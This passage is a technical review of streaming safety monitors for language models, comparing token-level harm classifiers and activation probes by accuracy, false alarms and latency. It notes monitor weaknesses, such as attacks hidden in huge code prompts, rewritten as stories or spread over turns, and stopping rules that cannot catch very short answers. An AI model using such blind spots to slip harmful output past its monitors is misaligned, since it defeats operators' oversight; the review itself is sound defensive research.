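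The last step is crude because it labels "boats" as harmful along with "Igniting" in a harmful sentence such as "Igniting fires in vehicles, such as cars, trucks, or boats". Li and colleagues had first tried two subtler methods. One selected words to which a model without safety training assigned a much higher probability than its safety-trained counterpart did. The other used GPT-4o-mini to delete words until the text was harmless. They inspected the results by hand and found neither method reliable. An SCM trained on the part-of-speech labels also scored higher, at 97.9, compared with 89.9 and 92.8 for the other two methods. That score measures correct decisions about whole answers, not whether the labels pick out the right words.

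SCM is a Qwen2.5 model with its output layer replaced by two small classifiers. One scores every token, and the other scores the whole answer from its last token. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

L = α L_token + (1 − α) L_answer + β L_logic

The first two parts penalise wrong scores for tokens and for whole answers. The third links the two. With c for the estimated probability that the whole answer is harmful and m for the highest score of any token in it:

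L_logic = −log(1 − c + c × m)

Suppose c is 0.9. If the highest token score is only 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the penalty is 1.27. If the highest score is 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The model therefore learns that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. The formula does not enforce the converse, because the penalty is zero whenever c is zero, even if some tokens have high scores. Only the token labels train the model not to flag harmless answers. Without the third part, the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM dropped from 97.9 to 92.5.

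After training, the developers remove the whole-answer classifier. During generation, the software counts the tokens that score above a threshold and stops the answer when the count reaches k. Li and colleagues call this rule delay-k. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced recall from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support, and use k = 4 in their main results.

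The flagged tokens don't have to be next to each other, and the count never resets, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped. Suppose a monitor flags 1 harmless token in 1,000, independently, and stops an answer at the fourth flag (k = 4). It would wrongly stop about 2 per cent of harmless answers with 1,000 tokens, but 57 per cent of those with 4,000.

To measure the benefit of the new training, Li and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on complete FineHarm answers. They tested these classifiers first on complete answers and then on answers in progress, with a new verdict after every token. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

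| Base model | Ordinary classifier, complete answers | Ordinary classifier, growing text | SCM, growing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT 0.4B | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

When checking answers as they were being written, the ordinary 7B classifier wrongly stopped 37 per cent of harmless ones, and SCM only 2 per cent. The 19-point difference in F1 probably exaggerates the benefit, because the ordinary 7B classifier did worse than the smaller versions even on complete answers, which suggests that its training went badly. The 10-point difference at 1.5B is a better guide. ModernBERT, an older type of model that can't write text, lost only three points without any special training.

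SCM stopped harmful answers after 18 per cent of their tokens on average, and it stopped more than 80 per cent of harmful answers within the first 30 per cent of their tokens. The typical harmful answer in FineHarm has about 416 words, so a reader who saw each token as it was generated would have read about 75 words before the answer stopped.

The test set is a tenth of FineHarm, and it is probably easier than real traffic. Li and colleagues started with 29,564 harmless answers and kept 16,245. Step 3 presumably removed most of the rest, because the language model had labelled at least one sentence in each as harmful. A streaming guard is likely to stop harmless answers like these by mistake.

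### Finding the first harmful token

Alibaba's Qwen team used a more resource-intensive method to produce its labels. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) describes both the whole-answer guard in the table above and a streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream. The streaming version has two classification heads, which are small output layers attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the prompt once it is complete, and the other rates the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe at every token.

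To train the second head, the team had to find the point in each harmful answer where the harm begins. The procedure works as follows:

1. For every token, several language models take the answer up to that token and write a number of continuations, called rollouts.
2. The whole-answer guard classifies each completed text. If at least 85 per cent are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate.
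3. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the text up to that token, with instructions not to guess what comes next.
4. The first token that both tests call unsafe is the boundary. The tokens before it count as safe, and the boundary token and everything after it get the label of the whole answer.

The team chose 85 per cent because that figure agreed well with human labels in a pilot. The third step corrects a weakness of the first two. Some language models continue almost any opening in a harmful way, so harmful rollouts don't prove that the text so far is harmful.

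This method takes a lot of computation. With ten rollouts per token, a 400-token answer would need 4,000 continuations and 4,000 verdicts. *SingProbe Technical Report* criticises the method for requiring so much computation, and uses only answer-level labels in its own training.

Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. The team calls this debouncing, an electronics term for ignoring the brief flicker of a switch. Unlike delay-k, the rule doesn't add up scattered errors. For the monitor that wrongly flags 1 token in 1,000, it would reduce false alarms to about 0.1 per cent of 1,000-token answers and 0.4 per cent of 4,000-token answers, again assuming independent errors.

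The streaming guard is slightly less accurate than the whole-answer version. On English answers, F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.1 for the 8B model and from 83.7 to 81.8 for the 4B model. The Qwen team attributes the average loss of about two points to the missing context. But the 8B model also lost 1.7 points on English prompts, which both versions read in full, so some of the loss must come from replacing a written verdict with a classification head or from the different training.

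The team also tested whether the guard flags harm at the right point. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 harmful answers, and in 86 per cent of them the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. In about two thirds of 569 texts that included the model's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly, the guard detected the harm within the first 128 tokens.

### Predicting harm before it appears

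Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to detect when an answer has become harmful. StreamGuard, published in April 2026 by Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, is trained to predict whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. Their example is "To build a bomb, first you must". Most continuations would be harmful, but a guard that looks for the point where the answer becomes harmful may let this text pass because it contains no instructions yet.

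StreamGuard's target for each position is the expected harm of the finished answer. With x for the prompt, y₁ to yₜ for the answer so far, z for a possible continuation, and h for a harm score between 0 and 1:

V(x, y₁, …, yₜ) = E[h(x, y₁, …, yₜ, z)]

The expectation is an average over likely continuations. It can't be calculated exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimate it from 16 rollouts, four from each of two Llama and two Qwen models. The whole-answer version of Qwen3Guard scores each rollout, and the average score becomes the training target. If it scores 12 rollouts as harmful and four as harmless, the target is 0.75.

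Qwen's procedure would label the same position safe, because 75 per cent is below its threshold. Even if all 16 rollouts were harmful, the judge model could still classify the text so far as harmless. Both methods use rollouts as evidence, but they differ in how they treat harmless text whose likely continuations are harmful.

If h is always 0 or 1, then 1 − V is the probability of a safe ending. FUDGE and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn this probability from the final label of each text, which amounts to estimating V from a single continuation. The estimate is very noisy for any one answer, but a classifier trained on thousands of harmful and harmless answers that start with "I" will learn something close to the average. With 16 rollouts, the classifier needs fewer examples to learn this average.

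On six sets of English answers, the 8B version of StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size. On Qwen's 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard raised a flag before the end of the marked sentence in 92.6 per cent of cases and missed 4.9 per cent, compared with 89.9 and 7.9 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Both flagged about 4.5 per cent of the harmless answers in XSTest, whose prompts sound dangerous but are not.

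Kavumba and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the 16 scores into a target:

| Target | Flagged in time | Missed | Harmless XSTest answers flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Highest score | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Lowest score | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

A guard trained on the worst continuation reacts sooner, but also stops 50 per cent more harmless answers. The choice of models that write the continuations matters almost as much. With continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, StreamGuard flagged 93.8 per cent of the harmful answers in time, but with Qwen2.5 7B alone only 85.9 per cent. Because any forecast of harm depends partly on which models wrote the continuations, a host would ideally generate them with the model it wants to protect, but it might then have to retrain the guard for every new model.

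The method has practical advantages over boundary labels. Its targets are attached to stretches of text rather than to token numbers, so developers can reuse them for a guard with a different tokeniser. A guard based on Google's small Gemma 3 1B and trained on reused targets reached an F1 of 81.3 and missed 3.5 per cent of the 813 answers. The rollouts also don't have to cover every token. F1 stayed at 81.9 with targets at the first token and every eighth one after that.

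### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

The results on those 813 answers are less informative than they look, because the test measures how quickly a guard reacts but hardly measures whether it can wait for the marked sentence. Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote that the marked sentence is the first one in 91 per cent of the answers. All the answers are harmful, so a program that flagged everything at the first token would always be in time.

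A similar imbalance in the training data can teach a guard to ignore the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) report in *HaloGuard 2.0* that this happened to a small streaming guard they trained on 478,532 answers, of which 144,721 were harmful. Only 2.2 per cent of the harmful answers contained any harmless text before the harm began, so a guard could do well in training by judging the prompt alone, before the answer started.

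This was tested with matched pairs, each containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt. The guard judged only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly, and presumably gave both answers the same verdict in most of the others.

Lenin and colleagues needed several attempts to fix the problem. In one, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false alarms but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began classifying whole topics as safe. In another, they added matched pairs whose safe and harmful answers came from different language models. The share of pairs judged correctly rose to 88 per cent, but average F1 on the standard test sets improved by only 0.16. They suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

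The final version uses 106,043 new answers, and the same model generated both halves of each pair. About half of the harmful answers begin with harmless text, such as a caveat or a refusal. The developers generated this opening and the harmful continuation separately, so they know where the harm starts and don't need rollouts to find it. They trained a copy of the guard on the new data and averaged its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round, the retrained copy on its own had done worse than the original.

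HaloGuard also has a different stopping rule, which stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Debouncing alone can never stop a one-token answer, and delay-k with k = 4 can never stop a three-token answer, however harmful it is. Such short answers are rare in test sets, so average scores don't show this weakness.

Results on the six sets of English answers, with Qwen's guards in their strict mode, are as follows:

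| Guard | Reads | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B | Token by token | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Complete answer | 83.6 |
| StreamGuard 8B | Token by token | 81.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B | Token by token | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Token by token | 80.4 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 before the correction | Token by token | 72.8 |

A model with 0.8 billion parameters thus matches a whole-answer guard ten times its size, but the comparison favours the smaller model. Lenin and colleagues designed the new training data partly around the mistakes their guard had made on these same six test sets. They kept the test answers out of the training data, but still gave the guard extra training on the kinds of cases the tests contain. They also chose the two thresholds on the test sets, but this matters less because F1 was still 83.3 when they chose them on one half and tested on the other. Their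 guard is weakest on WildGuardTest, where it misses 30 per cent of harmful answers.

Running on one H100 graphics card, the guard can check the next token of 64 answers in 23.7 milliseconds, which the developers express as 0.37 milliseconds per token. But each of the 64 readers still has to wait the full 23.7 milliseconds for a verdict. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so the guard is slightly too slow to keep up unless it sometimes checks two tokens at once.

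### Stopping harm already written or harm to come

The argument for forecasting is that it allows earlier intervention. A guard that detects the boundary can act only after the model has generated the first harmful token, and debouncing delays it by another token. If the software releases every token immediately, the reader has already seen both. This hardly matters for most kinds of harm, since two tokens of a poison recipe are useless. Forecasting helps more when a boundary guard would need several sentences to detect the harm.

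The objection to stopping an answer because of a forecast is that a suspicious opening can still lead to a harmless answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If the guard stops answers with a forecast of 0.75, one in four of them would have been harmless even if the forecast is perfect. The error is larger if the protected model is more careful than the models that wrote the rollouts. If it would give the harmful version only 5 times in 100, 95 of every 100 stops are mistakes.

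A forecasting guard is not transparent in Ligatti and colleagues' sense, because it interrupts answers that have not broken the rule and might never break it. An operator may accept such interruptions for instructions on making weapons, where a single miss could do serious harm, but probably not for questions about medicines.

Forecasting also makes it harder to say what counts as judging the prompt. Before the answer starts, a forecaster's only input is the prompt, so it must give both answers in a matched pair the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the forecaster stops both. This behavior follows from the forecaster's training target, though Lenin and colleagues treat it as a fault in the guard.

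The published results don't settle the dispute. XSTest has only about 370 harmless answers, and the false alarms of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on it differ by less than one answer. False alarm rates are much higher on harder tests. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o's answers to four collections of sensitive but harmless requests. The smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 28 per cent of these answers, and the 8B version blocked 11 per cent. In one of their examples, a guard stops a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

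A service that can hold text back has less need to predict harm, because a guard can wait until the model has written something harmful and still act before the reader sees it. SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, works this way. The software collects tokens until it reaches punctuation that ends a sentence. The guard then judges the whole answer up to that point while the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. If the verdict is "safe", the reader gets the checked sentence, so the display runs about one sentence behind the model.

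The guard is a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it first on complete conversations and then on conversations cut off at the end of a sentence. In harmful answers, they placed more of the cuts around the first harmful sentence, so that the training data included many examples that ended just before or just after the answer became harmful.

Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5 per cent of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4 per cent of safe ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B caught 70 per cent in the same span and wrongly flagged 9.3 per cent. One of the five sets, StreamSafe, comes from the same source as SentGuard's training data, but SentGuard also led on WildGuardTest, by 89 per cent to 53. SentGuard's false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5 per cent on WildGuardTest to 15 per cent on Safe-RLHF.

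Training on unfinished conversations seems to account for much of this. A version of SentGuard trained only on complete conversations caught 61 per cent of the harmful WildGuardTest answers within two sentences, compared with 89 per cent for the full version. Yu and colleagues argue that a lower threshold doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it persists later in the answers. But a lower threshold could also produce an improvement that persists, and the comparison doesn't include false alarms.

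Checking sentences instead of tokens also adds little delay. The "sentences" are about ten tokens each, and the guard takes 36 milliseconds to check each one. In a simulation with answers of 160 tokens, pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. Letting the model keep writing during the checks added only 36 milliseconds, for the last check, at any speed from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished sentences faster than the guard could check them, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

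FreoStream, also from June 2026, uses a forecast for the opposite purpose, to overrule a flag. Its first stage is an ordinary streaming guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.6 billion parameters. When this guard flags a token, a second copy of the same model, with a small set of additional trained weights, takes three steps:

1. It predicts in a few words how the answer will continue.
2. It reasons about whether the text so far and the predicted continuation are harmful together.
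3. It gives its own verdict.

The software blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In the overdose example, the second model could predict that the text will go on to explain prevention, and so let it continue.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on answers from GPT-4o to the four collections of harmless requests and to harmful requests disguised by four jailbreak methods. They also tested it without each of its two main components, the second opinion and some further training of the first-stage guard:

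| System | Harmless answers blocked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.6B | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| FreoStream without the second opinion | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| FreoStream without the further training | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The second opinion removed three quarters of the wrongful blocks and let only about half a percentage point more attacks through. With DeepSeek-R1 as the protected model, it cut wrongful blocks from 20.9 to 9.4 per cent without making attacks more successful. Small differences in these figures deserve little weight, since Wang and colleagues give two quite different baseline attack success rates for the 8B guard: 24 per cent against GPT-4o in one table and 18 per cent for an unnamed model in another.

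The further training is responsible for the better defence against attacks, but probably not for the reason the paper gives. Wang and colleagues want the first-stage guard to learn from the reasoning examples without picking up anything unrelated to safety. They calculate two gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights: g_r for the reasoning examples and g_s for ordinary token labels. They keep only the part of g_r that lies along g_s and add it to g_s. With λ for its weight:

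c = (g_r · g_s) / |g_s|²

new gradient = g_s + λ c g_s = (1 + λc) g_s

As written, the result is a multiple of g_s, so the reasoning examples can lengthen, shorten or reverse a training step but can't otherwise change its direction. The improvement more likely comes from the additional token labels, which cover answers to prompts rewritten as jailbreaks.

The second check also takes time, because the second model may generate up to 1,024 tokens before it produces a result. The protected model keeps generating text in the meantime. If the software holds that text back, every false alarm pauses the stream, even when the second check corrects it.

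## Reading the model's own activations while it writes, from 2025

A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations the protected model has already computed. It therefore reuses most of the processing needed to understand the text, whereas a separate guard has to process the answer from scratch.

The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

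score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u)

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 0.3. The total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the score is 0.69. A probe on one layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights and one constant. The model does well over a million times as many multiplications for each token, so the probe adds almost no computation.

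To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the frozen model, saves the activations, and fits w and b so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to study what each layer of a neural network contributes, not as a safety measure. In their networks, linear probes separated the classes better at deeper layers. They explained this as a side effect of training, which requires the classes to be separable at the last layer. A language model's last layer is instead trained to predict the next token, so an earlier layer may be best for detecting harm.

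### One step behind the text

PGuard's lag of one step applies to any probe that scores an answer token by token. For token t, the order of events is:

1. A forward pass ends with the logits for position t, and the software draws token t. The token has no activation yet.
2. The next pass takes token t as its input. Each layer computes an activation for it, and the pass ends with the logits for position t + 1.
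3. The probe scores token t from its activation. If the score is below the threshold, the software releases token t and draws token t + 1. Otherwise it withholds token t and stops.

The software therefore has to hold each token for one step. A probe on a middle layer can finish before the pass does, since layer 18 of 36, for example, is done about halfway through.

### How large a classifier a probe can replace

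Anthropic became interested in probes because of the cost of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of that added cost they could save by reusing computation from the model being screened.

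The researchers trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons on roughly 70,000 synthetic examples, half of them harmless. The test set included prompts disguised in ways that were absent from the training data, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a Claude model in an earlier red-teaming exercise. They scored the detectors at false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, because a detector with a higher rate is no use in production.

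A prompt has many activations, so a probe needs a rule for combining them. The most obvious rule averages them all. The moving-average probe instead scores every token separately, with sₜ for the score of token t, and keeps a running average that forgets quickly:

Eₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 Eₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value of E anywhere in the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, and w · h + b is −3 for all of them except ten consecutive harmful ones, where it is +3. Averaging over all the tokens gives a score of 0.0477, compared with 0.0474 for an entirely harmless prompt, while the moving average reaches 0.95.

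Cunningham and colleagues also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, leaving the original unchanged. The copy reuses the output of the layers below it. For this classifier and one of the probes, the software adds a question about biological harm after the prompt, which takes extra computation.

| Detector | Cost, as share of the main model's | Cost of a separate classifier that does about as well |
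|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the prompt | 0.1% | Below 0.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe on the added question | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | 25% |

The figures in the middle column are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

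On data like its training data, the single retrained layer had a loss as high as that of much smaller classifiers, even though it did far better than they did on the unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that detectors based on larger models generalise better, and that ordinary validation doesn't reveal this. The result is encouraging, but nobody had attacked these detectors directly. The red-teamers had been trying to beat other classifiers on other Claude models, and a probe may be easier to evade because it is part of the model under attack. Anthropic later used a probe, which needs little compute, as the first stage of a cascade in Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026).

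### Very long prompts and Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes under harder conditions. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts about a million tokens. The team trained them mostly on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden at the start, at the end or near the end of huge collections of program code.

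One of their probes uses attention. It learns which tokens to weight heavily, with a softmax like the one in the model's own layers. This works on short prompts but less well on long ones. A harmful token with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one makes up half the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.1 per cent in a prompt of a million. The remedy is to compute the weighted average separately for every window of ten tokens and take the highest result.

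| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
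| Attention probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, as the arithmetic above suggests. Anthropic's moving average found them, but it also flagged one in seven of the harmless long prompts, because it takes the maximum score over all tokens and a million-token prompt gives it a million chances to be wrong. It also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. The ten-token windows handled long prompts almost as well as training on long prompts did, and that training took 22 times as much compute.

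The window probe did worse in the last two columns. It missed a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included multi-turn attacks, and two fifths of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. No probe was best under all conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the text and a written instruction, missed about half as many attacks as the window probe in both columns, but at more than 10,000 times the cost.

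Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. They did not test whether a probe can flag an answer partway through. Even their results for prompts need some caution, because they trained each probe 100 times with different random starts and kept the version that did best on validation data. Many of the differences between the top probes are within the margin of error.

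### Kelp, NExT-Guard and SIREN

When a probe reads an answer as it grows, its false alarms add up, as they do for text-based guards. In October 2025, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, gave a probe a memory to steady its scores. The detector, from Alibaba, has 20 million weights. It keeps a vector s that summarises the evidence of risk so far, and at each token mixes in a new estimate ŝ:

sₜ = (1 − z) sₜ₋₁ + z ŝₜ

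The detector computes a number z between 0 and 1 from the new activation and the old memory. Strong evidence gives a high z and overwrites the memory, while ambiguous text leaves most of it in place. The memory starts as a summary of the prompt.

Kelp learns only from whole-answer labels. Its training rule treats the first ten tokens of every answer as safe and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens in between, it penalises scores that jump around or fall. On answers to WildGuard prompts, the memory alone gave an F1 of 0.84 when only the last token counted and 0.51 when any token could stop the answer. Adding the training rule raised the any-token F1 to 0.83. Kelp reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5 to 2.0 per cent, while SafeDecoding, which adjusts token probabilities, reduced it to 14.4. Kelp added 0.42 milliseconds per token, or 1.9 per cent of the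 total time.

However, the rule is a guess about where harm occurs in an answer. The guess is wrong when an answer is harmful from the first word or ends with ten harmless words of reassurance.

NExT-Guard does without token labels in a different way. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, pass each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites it as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features often correspond to something recognisable, such as violence. For each feature j, they compare its strength in unsafe and safe texts, where μ is the average and s the standard deviation:

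dⱼ = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (s_unsafe + s_safe)

The method keeps the 32 or so features with the highest values. A token's risk is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by that feature's d. The software stops the answer when the risk crosses a threshold.

The main version of NExT-Guard reads the activations of Qwen3Guard, a separate guard model, so that model still has to run. NExT-Guard also works on plain Qwen3-8B, with F1 scores between 80 and 85 if the features come from a middle or late layer. In the main comparison on answers, it averages 84.3, against 77.0 for the best existing streaming guard. Nearly all of that lead comes from one data set, SafeRLHF, where the scores are 88.8 and 63.7. NExT-Guard is three points behind on BeaverTails and level on Aegis 2.0.

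Fang and colleagues also had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers. NExT-Guard's stopping points were distributed much like these marks, while Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop too early. The similar distribution doesn't show that NExT-Guard stopped each answer at the right token, because a guard could match the marks overall and still stop many individual answers in the wrong place.

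*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) describes SIREN, which reads every layer. SIREN first trains a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. It then keeps the entries with the largest remaining weights, scales them according to how well their layer's probe did, and feeds them all into a small neural network. The single-layer probes did best in the middle of the model, with an F1 of about 79, and combining the layers added another eight points. In a small Llama model, using just 571 of the 32,706 entries gave an F1 of 84.0, and using 4,214 raised it only to 85.8.

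On the Qwen3-4B model, SIREN's average F1 was 86.7, compared with 83.4 for the version of Qwen3Guard built on the same model. But SIREN had the considerable advantage of training on the training portions of the same seven data sets. Jiao and colleagues also report that SIREN catches more harmful text than Qwen3Guard-Stream while an answer is still in progress, even though it wasn't trained to do this. That result concerns harmful examples and gives little information about false alarms. A later test of SIREN by the ADTGuard team suggests that false alarms are a serious problem. On one set of answers, SIREN's F1 dropped from 79 to 56 when a high score at any token was enough to stop the answer.

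### ADTGuard

In October 2026, Wei, Yang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *ADTGuard*. Their detector has three main parts and about 16 million weights. It reads a frozen model and was designed to hold each token until that token passes the check.

The router chooses which of the protected model's layers to read, though the model still runs all of them. A small attention network takes the input embeddings of the answer so far, together with a summary of the prompt, and produces a vector for the current token. The router compares this vector with a learned key for each layer, as attention does with tokens, and selects the four layers with the highest scores. A softmax over those four scores sets each layer's weight.

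The tracker then uses two recurrent networks, which carry a running state from each input to the next. The first processes the four activations at each token, from the shallowest layer to the deepest, and summarises them. The second processes the answer token by token, and its state starts from the prompt summary. The first network's summary controls the size of the second network's update, so the activations at each token affect how fast the risk estimate can change. The output is a risk score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer up to that token.

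The third part, which the paper calls Risk-Onset Target Refinement, produces token labels from answer labels during training. Tokens in harmless answers always have a target of 0. For harmful answers the procedure is:

1. In the first of five rounds of training, every token gets a target of 1.
2. In each later round, the software takes the scores the detector gave the tokens in the round before. It keeps only the increases from one token to the next and divides them by their total.
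3. Adding these shares up from the start gives a profile c, which rises from near 0 to 1.
4. The new target is β + (1 − β)c. The value of β falls from 1 in the first round to 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0.

Take a harmful answer of five tokens with invented scores, and count the first score as an increase from zero:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the previous round | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
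| Profile c | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target if β = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Target if β = 0 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The large jump at token 4 now marks where the harm begins, and the detector is no longer trained to label the opening words as harmful. In one real training example, the average target in the first quarter of the answer fell from 1 to 0.06 over the five rounds.

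This works only if the detector's early scores are roughly right, because it learns from them. Common opening words should score lower even in the first round, because they also occur in harmless answers. Wei and colleagues prove that the target formula is the best compromise between the answer label and the profile, under a standard measure of the distance between distributions. The proof takes the profile as given, and there were no human labels to check whether the jumps come in the right place.

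They added the parts one at a time to a simple token classifier of about the same size, using answers to prompts from a collection called S-Eval:

| Detector | F1, last token decides | Streaming F1, any token can stop the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple token classifier | 87.31 | 86.05 |
| With the router | 88.06 | 86.09 |
| With the tracker as well | 92.83 | 87.51 |
| With refined labels as well | 93.58 | 93.58 |
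| With a penalty for falling scores as well | 93.67 | 93.57 |

The refined labels account for most of the improvement in streaming. In a related experiment, a detector trained with a target of 1 for every token of a harmful answer throughout training wrongly stopped 137 of 467 harmless answers and missed 10 of 533 harmful ones. With refined labels, it wrongly stopped far fewer harmless answers (38) but missed about three times as many harmful ones (31).

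The evidence for choosing layers token by token is much weaker. The router barely improved results by itself, and the experiment never tested the tracker with a fixed set of layers. Reading four layers instead of one improved results by 1.7 points. Nearly three quarters of the router's selections were layers 20 to 22.

For the comparison with text-based guards, Wei and colleagues gave each guard extra training on the data set in question. The streaming F1 scores against Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B were:

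| Data set | ADTGuard on Qwen3-8B Base | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B |
|---|---|---|
| S-Eval prompts, new answers | 93.6 | 92.8 |
| WildGuard prompts, new answers | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| BeaverTails | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| WildGuard, original answers | 73.9 | 78.3 |

ADTGuard leads on four of the five, but three of those leads are under a point and come from a single training run. It loses by more than four points on the original WildGuard answers, where SentGuard also beats it. Its only large lead is on new answers to WildGuard prompts, written by Qwen3-8B, the chat version of the protected model. This might mean that a probe works best on text from its own model or a close relative, although its lead on S-Eval answers, which come from the same model, is small.

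ADTGuard's advantage over other probes is also uncertain. In the ADTGuard paper, Kelp scores 60.1 on new answers to WildGuard prompts, while ADTGuard scores 85.9. In Kelp's own paper, Kelp scored 83.3 on the WildGuard benchmark. Kelp's paper used the chat version of the protected model, while ADTGuard's used the base version, and the two teams set up the detector differently. If the figure from Kelp's paper is the fairer one, ADTGuard is ahead by about 2.6 points.

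Most of these tests replayed stored answers, and streaming F1 gives full credit even for a flag on the last token. In one live example, a user asked for polite-sounding ways to mock somebody's weight. ADTGuard first raised an alarm at token 105, after four taunts had reached the user. It withheld the remaining 132 tokens, which contained six more taunts.

Wei and colleagues measured the delay on a single A800 graphics card, with one request at a time. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, the total time rose from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, an increase of 2.33 milliseconds per token, or 12.36 per cent. The increase includes the additional pass for the last token. The wait for the first token rose by 24 milliseconds, from 104 to 127, mostly because the software has to hold that token for one decode step. The added time per token hardly changed with prompt length.

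Kelp's 0.42 milliseconds came from different hardware, but the large gap suggests that the router and tracker are fairly slow. Better engineering could probably reduce the delay, because the test ran the model and the detector one after the other. A busy server handles many answers in each pass, and the tests didn't measure how the percentage would change there.

### When the protected model changes

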